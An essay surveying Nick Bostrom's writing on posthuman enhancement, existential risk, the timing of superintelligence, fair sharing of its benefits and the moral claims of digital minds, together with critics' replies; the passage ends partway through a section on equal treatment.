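# Nick Bostrom's vision of a good posthuman future, 2008 to 2024

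## What a posthuman is, and why becoming one could be good

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Most readers know him for his work on existential risks, which he has defined since the early 2000s as risks that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, could pose such a risk. Over the same two decades, he has also written about what technology could achieve if it does not go wrong.

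That side of his work grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome basic biological limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, called human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people could learn to remould. The warnings and the hopes have a common root. If a catastrophe can count as existential because it curtails potential, someone has to say what the potential is, and the transhumanist essays are Bostrom's attempt. His main works on the subject are:

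- 2003: *Transhumanist Values*, a statement of what the movement wants and under what conditions.
- 2005: *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), a reply to opponents of human enhancement.
- 2008: *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the most careful version of the argument, in circulation from 2006.
- 2008: *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short fiction that he drafted around 2006 and was still revising in 2020.
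- 2014: *Superintelligence*, which pairs its warnings with a principle about who should benefit.
- 2021: *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, on minds that run on computers.
- 2024: *Deep Utopia*, on what people would live for if no practical problem needed their effort.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

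Bostrom's definition requires only one of the three capacities, so it is broader than the word "posthuman" suggests. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes the posthuman of transhumanist writing as a being so different in body, mind and feeling that it is no longer clearly human. Bostrom's definition would also include a woman who thought and felt as people do now but was still in full vigour at 170.

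Bostrom argues that some posthuman modes of being would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. A mode of being is a set of capacities and other general conditions of life that many different lives can share. He accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and that some people might have good reason not to become posthuman. The second claim does not follow from the first. It may have been better to be Joseph Haydn than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs might gain nothing from turning into Haydn if he did not survive the change.

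Bostrom sets aside whether anyone can make posthumans, what it would cost, how dangerous it would be and what it would do to society. By the value of a life he means how well it goes for the person living it. He assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status, and that posthumans would live in a society that suits them roughly as well as present society suits humans. So even if his argument succeeds completely, it does not show that anyone ought, all things considered, to try to make posthumans.

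### From present wishes to posthuman lives

The argument starts from choices people already make, such as buying cars with air bags, seeing doctors and demanding higher pay for dangerous work. Economists use such choices to estimate the "value of a statistical life", the price per death avoided that is implied by how people deal with small risks. Bostrom cites a meta-analysis that puts the median at about $7 million for American workers in their prime.

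People's statements about long life are a less reliable guide. In one survey Bostrom cites, researchers asked how long people would like to live, given their own expectations of old age, and only 27% chose 100 or more. When the same researchers later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people answer the open question in a way that shows they accept death gracefully, but treat the question about diet and exercise as a practical choice, though he admits that nobody knows. A simpler explanation is that many people probably had frailty in mind when they answered the first question, whereas diet and exercise suggest reaching 100 in decent health. Either explanation supports his main point that such answers change too easily to be strong evidence. Neither result shows that people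 want a posthuman life, since some people already reach 100.

Bostrom puts more trust in the judgment of people who already have a good than in that of people who don't. A study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. It found that 40.8% would give up none, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who would have decided on their behalf expected them to give up far more. Bostrom infers from such findings that a clear-headed woman of 90 knows better than she did at 20 what another year is worth at 90. The same should hold at 100, and at 150 if she is still well, so a posthuman lifespan would be worth having because each added year would be. He acknowledges that if the fear of death is irrational, those closest to death may be the worst judges.

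The patients' answers also raise a difficulty for the other two capacities. Although they were sick, most would have given up almost none of their remaining life to be well. Bostrom compares their case with paraplegia: many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with it, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living, apparently because they adapt. But if people adapt that well to losing a capacity, outsiders may also overrate what a new one would add. The evidence therefore supports longer life more clearly than it supports enhancing the other two capacities.

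Bostrom acknowledges that the evidence is thinner for cognition. He relies on anecdote and personal observation to claim that gifted people are at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A hundred dollars means less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but a deeper understanding of music does not seem to mean less to a musician than to someone with no ear for it. Because fame and money might explain the musician's interest, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and predicts that the most gifted would still work at least as hard at their gifts. He concedes that they may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. Improvements in emotion are even harder to judge, since what counts as an improvement depends on one's idea of good character. Bostrom thinks there may be valuable feelings that human brains are not equipped to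 have, and he compares present humans to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love.

Bostrom then extends the argument beyond the human range. If every gain in health or understanding is valuable up to the highest level any human has reached, it would be an odd coincidence if gains stopped being valuable exactly there. This seems right as an argument against a sudden stop, but it is weaker against a gradual levelling-off. Bostrom grants that it is difficult to tell whether the returns rise, hold steady or shrink beyond that level.

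Bostrom also argues from the number of possibilities. Far more lives, thoughts and feelings are open to beings with posthuman capacities than to humans, so he sees little reason to suppose that the best ones are all within human reach. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea, and tells the villagers that so vast a country probably holds great riches. The analogy makes it plausible that some posthuman modes of being are very good, which is all Bostrom's claim requires. But the larger range presumably includes more bad possibilities too. Unlike Bostrom, the sage has seen what he describes, and he reports things that the villagers can recognise as useful.

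Bostrom calls the argument defeasible, meaning that new information or better reasoning could overturn it. For instance, a critic might find a mistake that very old people make when they say they want another healthy year. Bostrom does not infer that posthuman life is good from the fact that people want more of what leads to it, because people today are not perfectly rational or fully informed, and they are not acquainted with posthuman life.

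Bostrom had addressed this lack of acquaintance earlier, in *Transhumanist Values*. The paper borrows a dispositional theory of value from the American philosopher David Lewis, which ties value to how a person is disposed to respond under ideal conditions. Under this theory, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to desire it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. You may therefore have values that you do not now recognise, because you have never encountered their objects or cannot think clearly enough about them. Some posthuman goods could be of this kind. Pursuing them would then mean following values we already have, and would not require us to prefer posthumans to humans.

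### Whether it would still be you

Even if a posthuman life would be good by our own values, becoming posthuman might replace us with someone else. Bloggs could become Haydn only by losing his memories, goals, skills and personality, and then there would be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom answers that becoming posthuman need not involve such losses. This is easiest to see with healthspan. Someone about to have an overnight treatment to stop ageing might fear that it would fail and kill her, but she would hardly fear that a successful treatment would end her existence.

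The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans do not extend that far. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that better memory would deal with forgetting. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults forget early childhood and toddlers make no plans for middle age.

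It is less clear whether a person would survive radical changes to how she thinks and feels. Bostrom lists seven conditions that would strengthen the case for survival. The case is strongest if the change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones, happens gradually over a long time, still lets her use her old capacities from time to time, and fits her life story and her idea of herself. It also helps if she chooses each step freely and competently, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions, and keeps many of her relationships. Bostrom does not think all seven conditions are necessary, and he objects to judging technological changes by a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

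"Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" compares becoming posthuman to growing up, which also changes a person enormously. On a generous notion of identity, the infant survives growing up, and a human could survive becoming posthuman too. On a strict notion, the infant does not survive, but nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune, so losing identity in that sense cannot be so bad. I see no easy reply to this for anyone who holds that deep change is a loss in itself.

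The comparison with growing up is a weaker guide to becoming posthuman, because parents have grown up themselves and can vouch for adulthood, and an infant has no settled way of life to give up.

One objection is that becoming posthuman could conflict with commitments an adult already has. Suppose Mr Bloggs has resolved never to go against his wife's deepest wishes, and she wishes above all that he stay human. Then becoming posthuman might be bad for him on the whole, however much he gained in health and understanding. Bostrom accepts this but calls it a special case, because most people's commitments would survive the change and greater powers could help them keep many of those commitments better.

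The other objection holds that a good life makes sense only within a way of life. A clover does well by thriving as a clover, so it would not be good for it to grow into a rhododendron. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only metaphorically, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she cares about or would care about. Her present nature gives her a reason to sleep for as long as she needs sleep, but no reason to remain a creature that needs it. He also argues that appealing to human nature does not help the objection. If the human purpose is to spread one's genes, no moral philosopher he knows of thinks that it defines a good life, and if it is to reason, as Aristotle held, then better reasoning would serve it. He replies only briefly to the worry that posthuman powers would make every challenge trivial, saying that there would be harder challenges, but he later discussed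 it at length in *Deep Utopia*.

### Whether we can understand what we would be choosing

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Vaccari objects to this argument. He argues that a future good can be a reason to act only if the person acting can understand it. Someone who has never gone kite-surfing can still agree to try it because it is safe, it looks like fun and she likes the idea of flying. Posthuman goods can't give people such reasons if they lie beyond human understanding. Vaccari also thinks the sum of these goods can't be calculated, because a posthuman future would result from countless separate choices by people with different values. He adds that greater capacities don't guarantee better lives, borrowing the example of Cynthia, who could have used her great gift for empathy to be a kind social worker but successfully swindles pensioners with it instead.

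He also rejects the appeal to Lewis, which he thinks asks people to treat an unknown as a reason. Here he draws on the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that a being with a dog's nose might delight in odours that disgust us, but that this gives us no reason to count the delight among our own values. In *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters between James Hughes, Bostrom and Agar, Bostrom agreed that nobody needs to defer to the tastes of a dog, or of just any posthuman. But he claimed that if we inspect our own values carefully, we find some that only posthuman capacities could fully satisfy. Agar answered that this misreads Lewis, whose theory concerns the values people have now, not those they might acquire after a lobotomy, years of heroin or a radical boost to the intellect. On Agar's reading, a drunk who wants to drive home is mistaken about her own values because she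 would drop the wish if she vividly pictured the dangers, and it is irrelevant that a perfectly rational being might drive well when drunk.

Lewis's theory answers only part of Vaccari's objection. It shows that something can be good by our own values even if we cannot now grasp it, so posthuman values need not be alien to us. But we cannot use it to identify which posthuman goods pass the test, because applying the test requires an acquaintance with them that we lack. Agar's reply also raises the question of whose clear-headed wanting is supposed to settle the matter. Bostrom's best answer probably lies in his conditions for preserving identity, though this goes beyond what Lewis proposed. If a woman changes slowly, by her own choice, and keeps her memories and old abilities, her later verdict has some claim to represent her earlier self's view, whereas a lobotomised patient's does not.

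Vaccari goes too far, however, when he concludes that posthumanity has no place in the ethics of enhancement. Not knowing what a posthuman life would be like can be a reason to try it, if we can turn back, even when it is no reason to commit to it permanently. There is also little mystery about the value of a longer healthspan. In the 2007 exchange, Bostrom pointed out that avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy, and that life expectancy would rise to roughly a thousand years without lethal diseases. Such a life is posthuman by his definition, and anyone who has been ill can understand part of its appeal. Vaccari's objection is strongest against the new thoughts and feelings posthumans might have, which are also what Bostrom writes about most enthusiastically.

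### The Letter from Utopia

Bostrom suggested in *Transhumanist Values* that works of the imagination might help people learn what posthuman life would mean, and *Letter from Utopia* is his own attempt at one. It is addressed to "Dear Human" and signed "Your Possible Future Self". The speaker writes on behalf of many contemporaries, none of whom will exist unless the readers bring them about. The speaker asks readers to recall the best moment of their lives and how quickly ordinary routine covered it over. That moment only hints at the speaker's happiness. In version 3.3, from 2020, Bostrom writes that it comes no closer to that happiness than the word "sun" in yellow ink comes to the sun.

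The speaker thus grants much of what Vaccari would later say, and tells the reader that she does not have to understand. If she remembers how good human life can be, she has a direction and can go one step at a time.

In Bostrom's vision, becoming posthuman takes three transformations, which match the three capacities in the philosophical paper. To secure life, people must defeat the causes of early death, then ageing, and eventually move their minds to more durable media. To expand cognition, they must raise both general intelligence and special faculties beyond those of any human genius, because there may be valuable things that humans can't perceive. To elevate well-being, they must remove the causes of suffering in the brain and develop enjoyments that nobody has yet had.

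The speaker offers no plan or timetable for reaching Utopia, and denies that it is a place or a form of social organisation. The speaker also warns that pursuing it may bring out the worst in people, and that many have been destroyed seeking a better future. Emotions have functions, so removing them carelessly could ruin what depends on them, and the speaker advises readers to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right.

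Bostrom dates the first version of *Letter from Utopia* to about 2006. The oldest surviving text (2005) is dated 31 December 2005 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded. In it, the speaker says that some of those waiting to exist are "possible artificial persons" whom the readers may one day create. The line recurs in the 2010 English version, in the French translation, *Lettre d'Utopie* (2010), and in version 3.3. Artificial minds were therefore among the beneficiaries from the start, years before Bostrom wrote at length about their moral claims.

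Other things changed between versions. In 2005 Bostrom compares ageing to a cage and humanity to a beast that may keep pacing after the bars break. By 2020 he compares the body to a self-combusting paper hut and tells the reader to keep liquid nitrogen ready, an allusion to freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The early text sets a target of "asymptotically zero involuntary mortality over cosmological timescales", which the later ones drop. The 2010 version has a series of questions and answers near the end that the 2005 text lacks, and Bostrom kept revising this series. He at first explained imperfection in Utopia as a measure of respect for things as they are and for their history. In version 3.3 it is how the inhabitants honour the wishes of the past and the commitments they made along the way. The promises also became weaker. The outcome "depends on your actions" in 2005,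 but in 2020 it is something the reader "can influence".

Andy Miah, a scholar of bioethics and culture, replied to Bostrom's Letter with a letter of his own. He posted *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007) under the signature "Your Previous Self", and his *Letter to Utopia* (2008) appeared in the same journal issue as Bostrom's Letter in April 2008. Miah finds the speaker's opening wish for peace and prosperity out of touch with a world where peace is scarce and prosperity very unevenly shared, and he distrusts anyone who claims to be superior. His strongest objection concerns bliss. He writes that he and his partner have grown closer through hardship, and that he cannot separate their happiness from it. He would gladly give up hardships like kidney stones, but he would keep those that come with raising a child. Bostrom's philosophical paper allows for such hardship, since Bostrom says there that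 a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited. The Letter, which describes pleasure sprinkled in the tea, leaves less room for it.

Miah also asks how people would know they had become wise enough to begin. Bostrom gives no test, and in the later versions the speaker adds a reason not to wait: "Guilt is our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner."

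## Who should share in the good future, and how soon

The guilt in *Letter from Utopia* rests on an argument Bostrom had already made in *Transhumanist Values*. That paper proposes one core value, exploring posthuman ways of living, and three conditions for realising it: global security, technological progress and wide access. Security means above all avoiding existential catastrophe, and Bostrom calls it the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the project. Wide access means that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, not only a tiny elite.

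Bostrom gives eight reasons for wide access. Some appeal to fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering. Others appeal to self-interest. Wide access makes it more likely that you and the people you care about will be included, and a project that promises something to everyone will attract more supporters.

Bostrom thinks the demand for wide access is a reason to hurry, though it might seem to be a reason to go slowly so that the rich don't get too far ahead. About 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the technology that might have let them become posthuman. Other things being equal, the sooner it arrives, the fewer people will miss it.

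This argument works only if it matters which people get the benefits. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine instantly and painlessly killing the six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He thinks we should strongly resist this, because creating the new people would not make up for six billion involuntary deaths. For similar reasons, he says, adding a new population of posthumans to the world would not be enough, and replacing the existing population with them would be worse.

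The comparison is inexact because most people who object to the replacement probably object to the killing, and slow research doesn't kill anyone. Someone could reject the replacement and still think that a better future for later generations would justify a long delay. Bostrom grants in the same essay that we may want future people to be posthuman because their lives would be better, whether or not any of us could join them.

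### Speed against safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, Bostrom (2003) reached a very different answer about delay. He first estimates how many potential lives are lost while the stars go unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people used the stars to power computers that ran human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

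Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices can probably shift when we settle them by only years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the good future lasts a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of it, which is also what a one-point cut in risk would gain. A longer future would justify an even longer delay.

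That calculation counts possible people as fully as actual ones. On a person-affecting view, morality is about benefiting those who exist or will exist anyway, not about creating additional happy beings. Bostrom's figures put deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If advanced technology would save everyone still alive when it arrived, and six billion people were alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million of them on average. That would justify a delay of about thirteen months, compared with more than ten million years if possible people count equally.

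Bostrom discusses the person-affecting view at the end of *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. That would be a disaster on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, but preventing it would not override every other goal. But Bostrom thinks technological forecasts are too unreliable to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below, say, 1%. Even a small chance of billions of years of enhanced life could be worth a great deal. Someone with a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would put more emphasis on speed.

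This last step assumes that years and powers don't become much less valuable as people get more of them, which Bostrom elsewhere admits is hard to know. It does not commit him to rushing, since *Transhumanist Values* treats security as nonnegotiable and supports speed only when other things are equal. Later writers mostly remembered the argument for safety. According to *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who use the phrase in arguments about the long-term future typically mean the loss from never settling the stars, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

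### The common good principle

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the reasoning. If several teams are close to building superintelligence and the first to succeed will gain enormously, each may neglect safety to win. Collaboration would ease that pressure. It would also slow progress enough to allow more considered decisions, reduce the damage from conflict, help teams share ideas about safety and spread the benefits more evenly.

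The guide also qualifies Bostrom's model of the race. A team gains nothing by winning if it destroys the world in the process, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful. In many versions of the model, racing reduces safety below the level people would want but doesn't eliminate it.

An agreement to share should be easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win, because it then works like insurance for everybody. Once one team is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign. But few people take the matter seriously that early, so Bostrom suggests beginning with a general principle. The size of the prize should also help. A second fortune usually adds less to someone's life than the first, so the winner would lose little by sharing. Bostrom recognises that this may change if money can buy a longer life, instead of entertainments that nobody has time for. That exception is awkward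 because longer life is among the main benefits he hopes for.

Bostrom also suggests that firms could pledge to share windfall profits. A firm would promise to distribute any profits above some huge threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, among all of humanity. The pledge would cost almost nothing to make, because hardly any firm expects to earn that much. For the same reason, making it proves little about a firm's intentions, and a firm that did pass the threshold could gain a great deal by breaking its word. One member of the reading group had a similar worry about the principle itself, that everybody would support it in advance but whoever took the lead would be unlikely to share with rivals.

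Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, agreed with much of the chapter but questioned some of its assumptions. In comments reproduced in the reading-group guide, he points out that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if AI development is long and gradual. He also doubts that safety and capability are as separate as Bostrom's race model implies, because customers may reward responsible firms and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. He thinks "AI" is too broad a category for planning collaboration, since the urgency depends on what people are building. These doubts apply mainly to Bostrom's race model. The moral case for sharing doesn't depend on that model, because people could lose out unfairly even if AI developed slowly and safely.

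The principle soon gained support among AI researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Principle 23 is nearly identical to Bostrom's, except that it puts the ethical ideals first and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The addition rules out building superintelligence for one country's advantage, but the principle includes no means of enforcing it.

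### What each person would be owed

Bostrom and two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, developed the idea further in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should shift a person's views about sharing, whatever those views are now, rather than defending a theory of justice.

The argument for universal benefit is based on shared risk. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger of superintelligence along with everyone else. Under this argument, she should in fairness receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. No one could compensate her after an extinction, so her compensation has to be that share.

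This seems right but incomplete, because a stake in success is different from consent. A surgeon who operates on someone without asking does not make up for it by sharing the fee with the patient. Bostrom and colleagues treat consent separately, as one of several principles that a rapid transition could undermine.

They call their second aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It means using a minute fraction of total resources to satisfy many values that would otherwise go unsatisfied because of their cost. For example, they calculate that 5% of world output could provide every person with $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its size at the time, or about six doublings. An extremely rich state might transform life everywhere by giving away 0.1% of its income, so whether it gave anything might matter much more than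 whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

The same reasoning applies to moral concerns that people hold only weakly. In a poor society, a planner who cares a little about animals may still allow factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough society, that slight concern would be enough for the planner to end factory farming, whereas a planner who didn't care at all would never end it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think the priority in a very rich future is to make sure generosity doesn't fall to zero.

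They also want power to be widely spread. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is part of the case for continuity, which means keeping enough order for agreements to hold and avoiding unnecessary upheavals in who has wealth and power. AI that replaced workers would shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own, and automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. But continuity also protects the already rich. The three acknowledge in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average, though they add that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality rather than a few lucky winners.

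These proposals still leave much undecided about "widely shared ethical ideals". A small share of resources can satisfy demanding values that nobody much opposes, but it can't settle a dispute between people who want a world with posthumans and people who want one without them. "Widely shared" could mean the ideals that most people hold today, those that the major moral traditions have in common, or those that people would accept after long reflection. The principle also doesn't specify who decides, or how large a share would count as benefiting someone. A modest income for everybody, with one company keeping the rest, might satisfy the wording. The reference to "humanity" also leaves open what people would owe to digital minds.

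Bostrom and colleagues leave the timing open. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, but they also want progress to come "soon enough" for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits. They say the right balance between these aims depends on one's values.

### The case for hurrying, revisited

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out what follows if only existing people count. He is responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will die if nobody builds it, and that 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

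His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, it cures ageing and keeps the death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, that limit would be 33%.

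People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A year's wait then lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the same year 2.5% of people die, but on average a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait costs about two points as well. In the model, waiting pays only while the risk is higher than roughly this level. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, counting all future years of life equally:

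| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of the model's results are sensitive to its assumptions. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, launching at once is optimal. If people discount future years at 3% a year, it is best never to launch. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is optimal again.

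Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

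The 2026 paper revives the urgency of Bostrom's 2003 writing, with a similar count of daily deaths and the same concern for people who will miss out. It adds an argument about fairness. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them have less time to wait, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. The paper also goes further than *Transhumanist Values*, which put avoiding existential catastrophe first. In the 2026 model, enough extra years of life can outweigh a risk of extinction.

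The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the argument reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want beyond their own well-being, such as a future for later generations. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step.

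In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to similar criticisms that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex view, and thinks each part is worth working out separately. He also said that if people could become safe individually and collectively, the same stance would favour a much slower pace. His reply is a fair defence of the method, since his earlier papers had mostly explored the opposite stance. It is less convincing as a defence of the surgery analogy, because a patient chooses the operation and risks only her own life.

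The model also conflicts with Bostrom's own ideas about sharing. He says in a footnote that the risk of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would be justified under the simplest model if the survivors could expect to live 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Yet almost everyone exposed to the danger would get nothing in return.

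## Digital minds and their claim on the future

Under the common good principle, superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a very rich future in which nobody benefits, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". He starts with an economy of emulations, human brains copied in enough detail to run on computers. Competition pushes them to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs from different firms, which do their arithmetic, find their words and eventually make their personal decisions. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, lose out. The economy might eventually contain systems more intricate than anything on Earth today, with none of them conscious.

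Bostrom also warns that computers could contain conscious beings whom nobody protects. A superintelligent AI trying to understand human psychology might simulate trillions of people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and then delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats. He calls such harm to minds inside a computer "mind crime". People could easily overlook it because they usually judge a computer by its effects on the outside world.

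Mind crime is possible only if some digital minds have moral status, which means that they or their interests matter for their own sake. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, illustrates this by comparing kicking over a pile of pebbles, which wrongs at most the person who stacked them, with kicking a dog, which harms the dog even if its owner doesn't mind. There is no agreed test for which digital minds have moral status. Bostrom thinks this is a reason for care, and compares careless developers to pest exterminators who hear knocking inside a sealed building and release the gas anyway because it might only be the wind.

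### Beings that gain more than humans do

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, published in a 2021 book on moral status, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the possibility that digital minds will have stronger claims than humans. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, so it would gain more than a human from the same amount of energy. A super-patient is a being with superhuman moral status, whose pain would matter more than the same pain in a human. Some philosophers deny that anyone could have a higher moral status than humans, so Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries.

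The idea comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick took as an objection to the theory. Shulman and Bostrom wrote of digital "utility monsters" in an early draft, but later dropped the term as potentially offensive to such beings.

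"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might surpass humans. Two of these, faster population growth and lower resource needs, don't depend on a particular theory of well-being. Because software is easy to copy, a digital population could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population grows in centuries. Each digital mind would probably also need fewer resources than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If the months are equally good, that is a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce.

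Speed also matters on most theories. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. The extra experience benefits the mind only if subjective time is what counts, which some philosophers dispute. A faster processor would benefit a mind that already exists, so even someone with a person-affecting view could care about speed.

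If well-being consists of pleasure, digital minds have two further advantages. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and the scarcity of high status, and designers could leave these limits out. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal adds nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and designers would not have to copy this imbalance.

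On another theory, a life goes well when its owner's preferences are satisfied. Designers could then create a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button once. Its wishes would take almost no resources to satisfy. A superhumanly strong preference is harder to define, because standard utility theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand doesn't change its choices. Giving every agent equal weight would avoid the problem, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a person.

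Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a person's life better however that person feels about them. A digital mind might pursue harder projects than any human could, without losing interest, and begin life with a perfect will to do right. The ninth path is the size of the mind. If well-being rises more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger, the best use of resources is many tiny minds. If it rises faster, the best use is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence, and much of a human brain seems to add little to awareness, since blind people lack sharp vision but are no less aware.

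In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers objects that the first path conflates individual and collective claims. A billion digital minds may have more well-being between them than a million humans, but this doesn't show that any one of them gets more out of a given resource than a human does. He allows that the passage may just be in the wrong section. He is right that numbers don't make any individual a super-beneficiary, although they still matter when many people claim shares of the same fund. Mathers also doubts that minds differ in how intense their pleasures can be, and suspects that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might never move on to anything else.

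Having nine paths makes the conclusion more robust, since digital minds would need only one. But every path assumes that digital minds can have well-being, and adding more paths doesn't support that assumption.

### Why equal treatment would break down

Shulman and Bostrom think the problem arises for many moral views besides utilitarianism. Many people support a basic income for everyone, one vote per person and the freedom to have children. These ideas are compatible partly because humans reproduce slowly.

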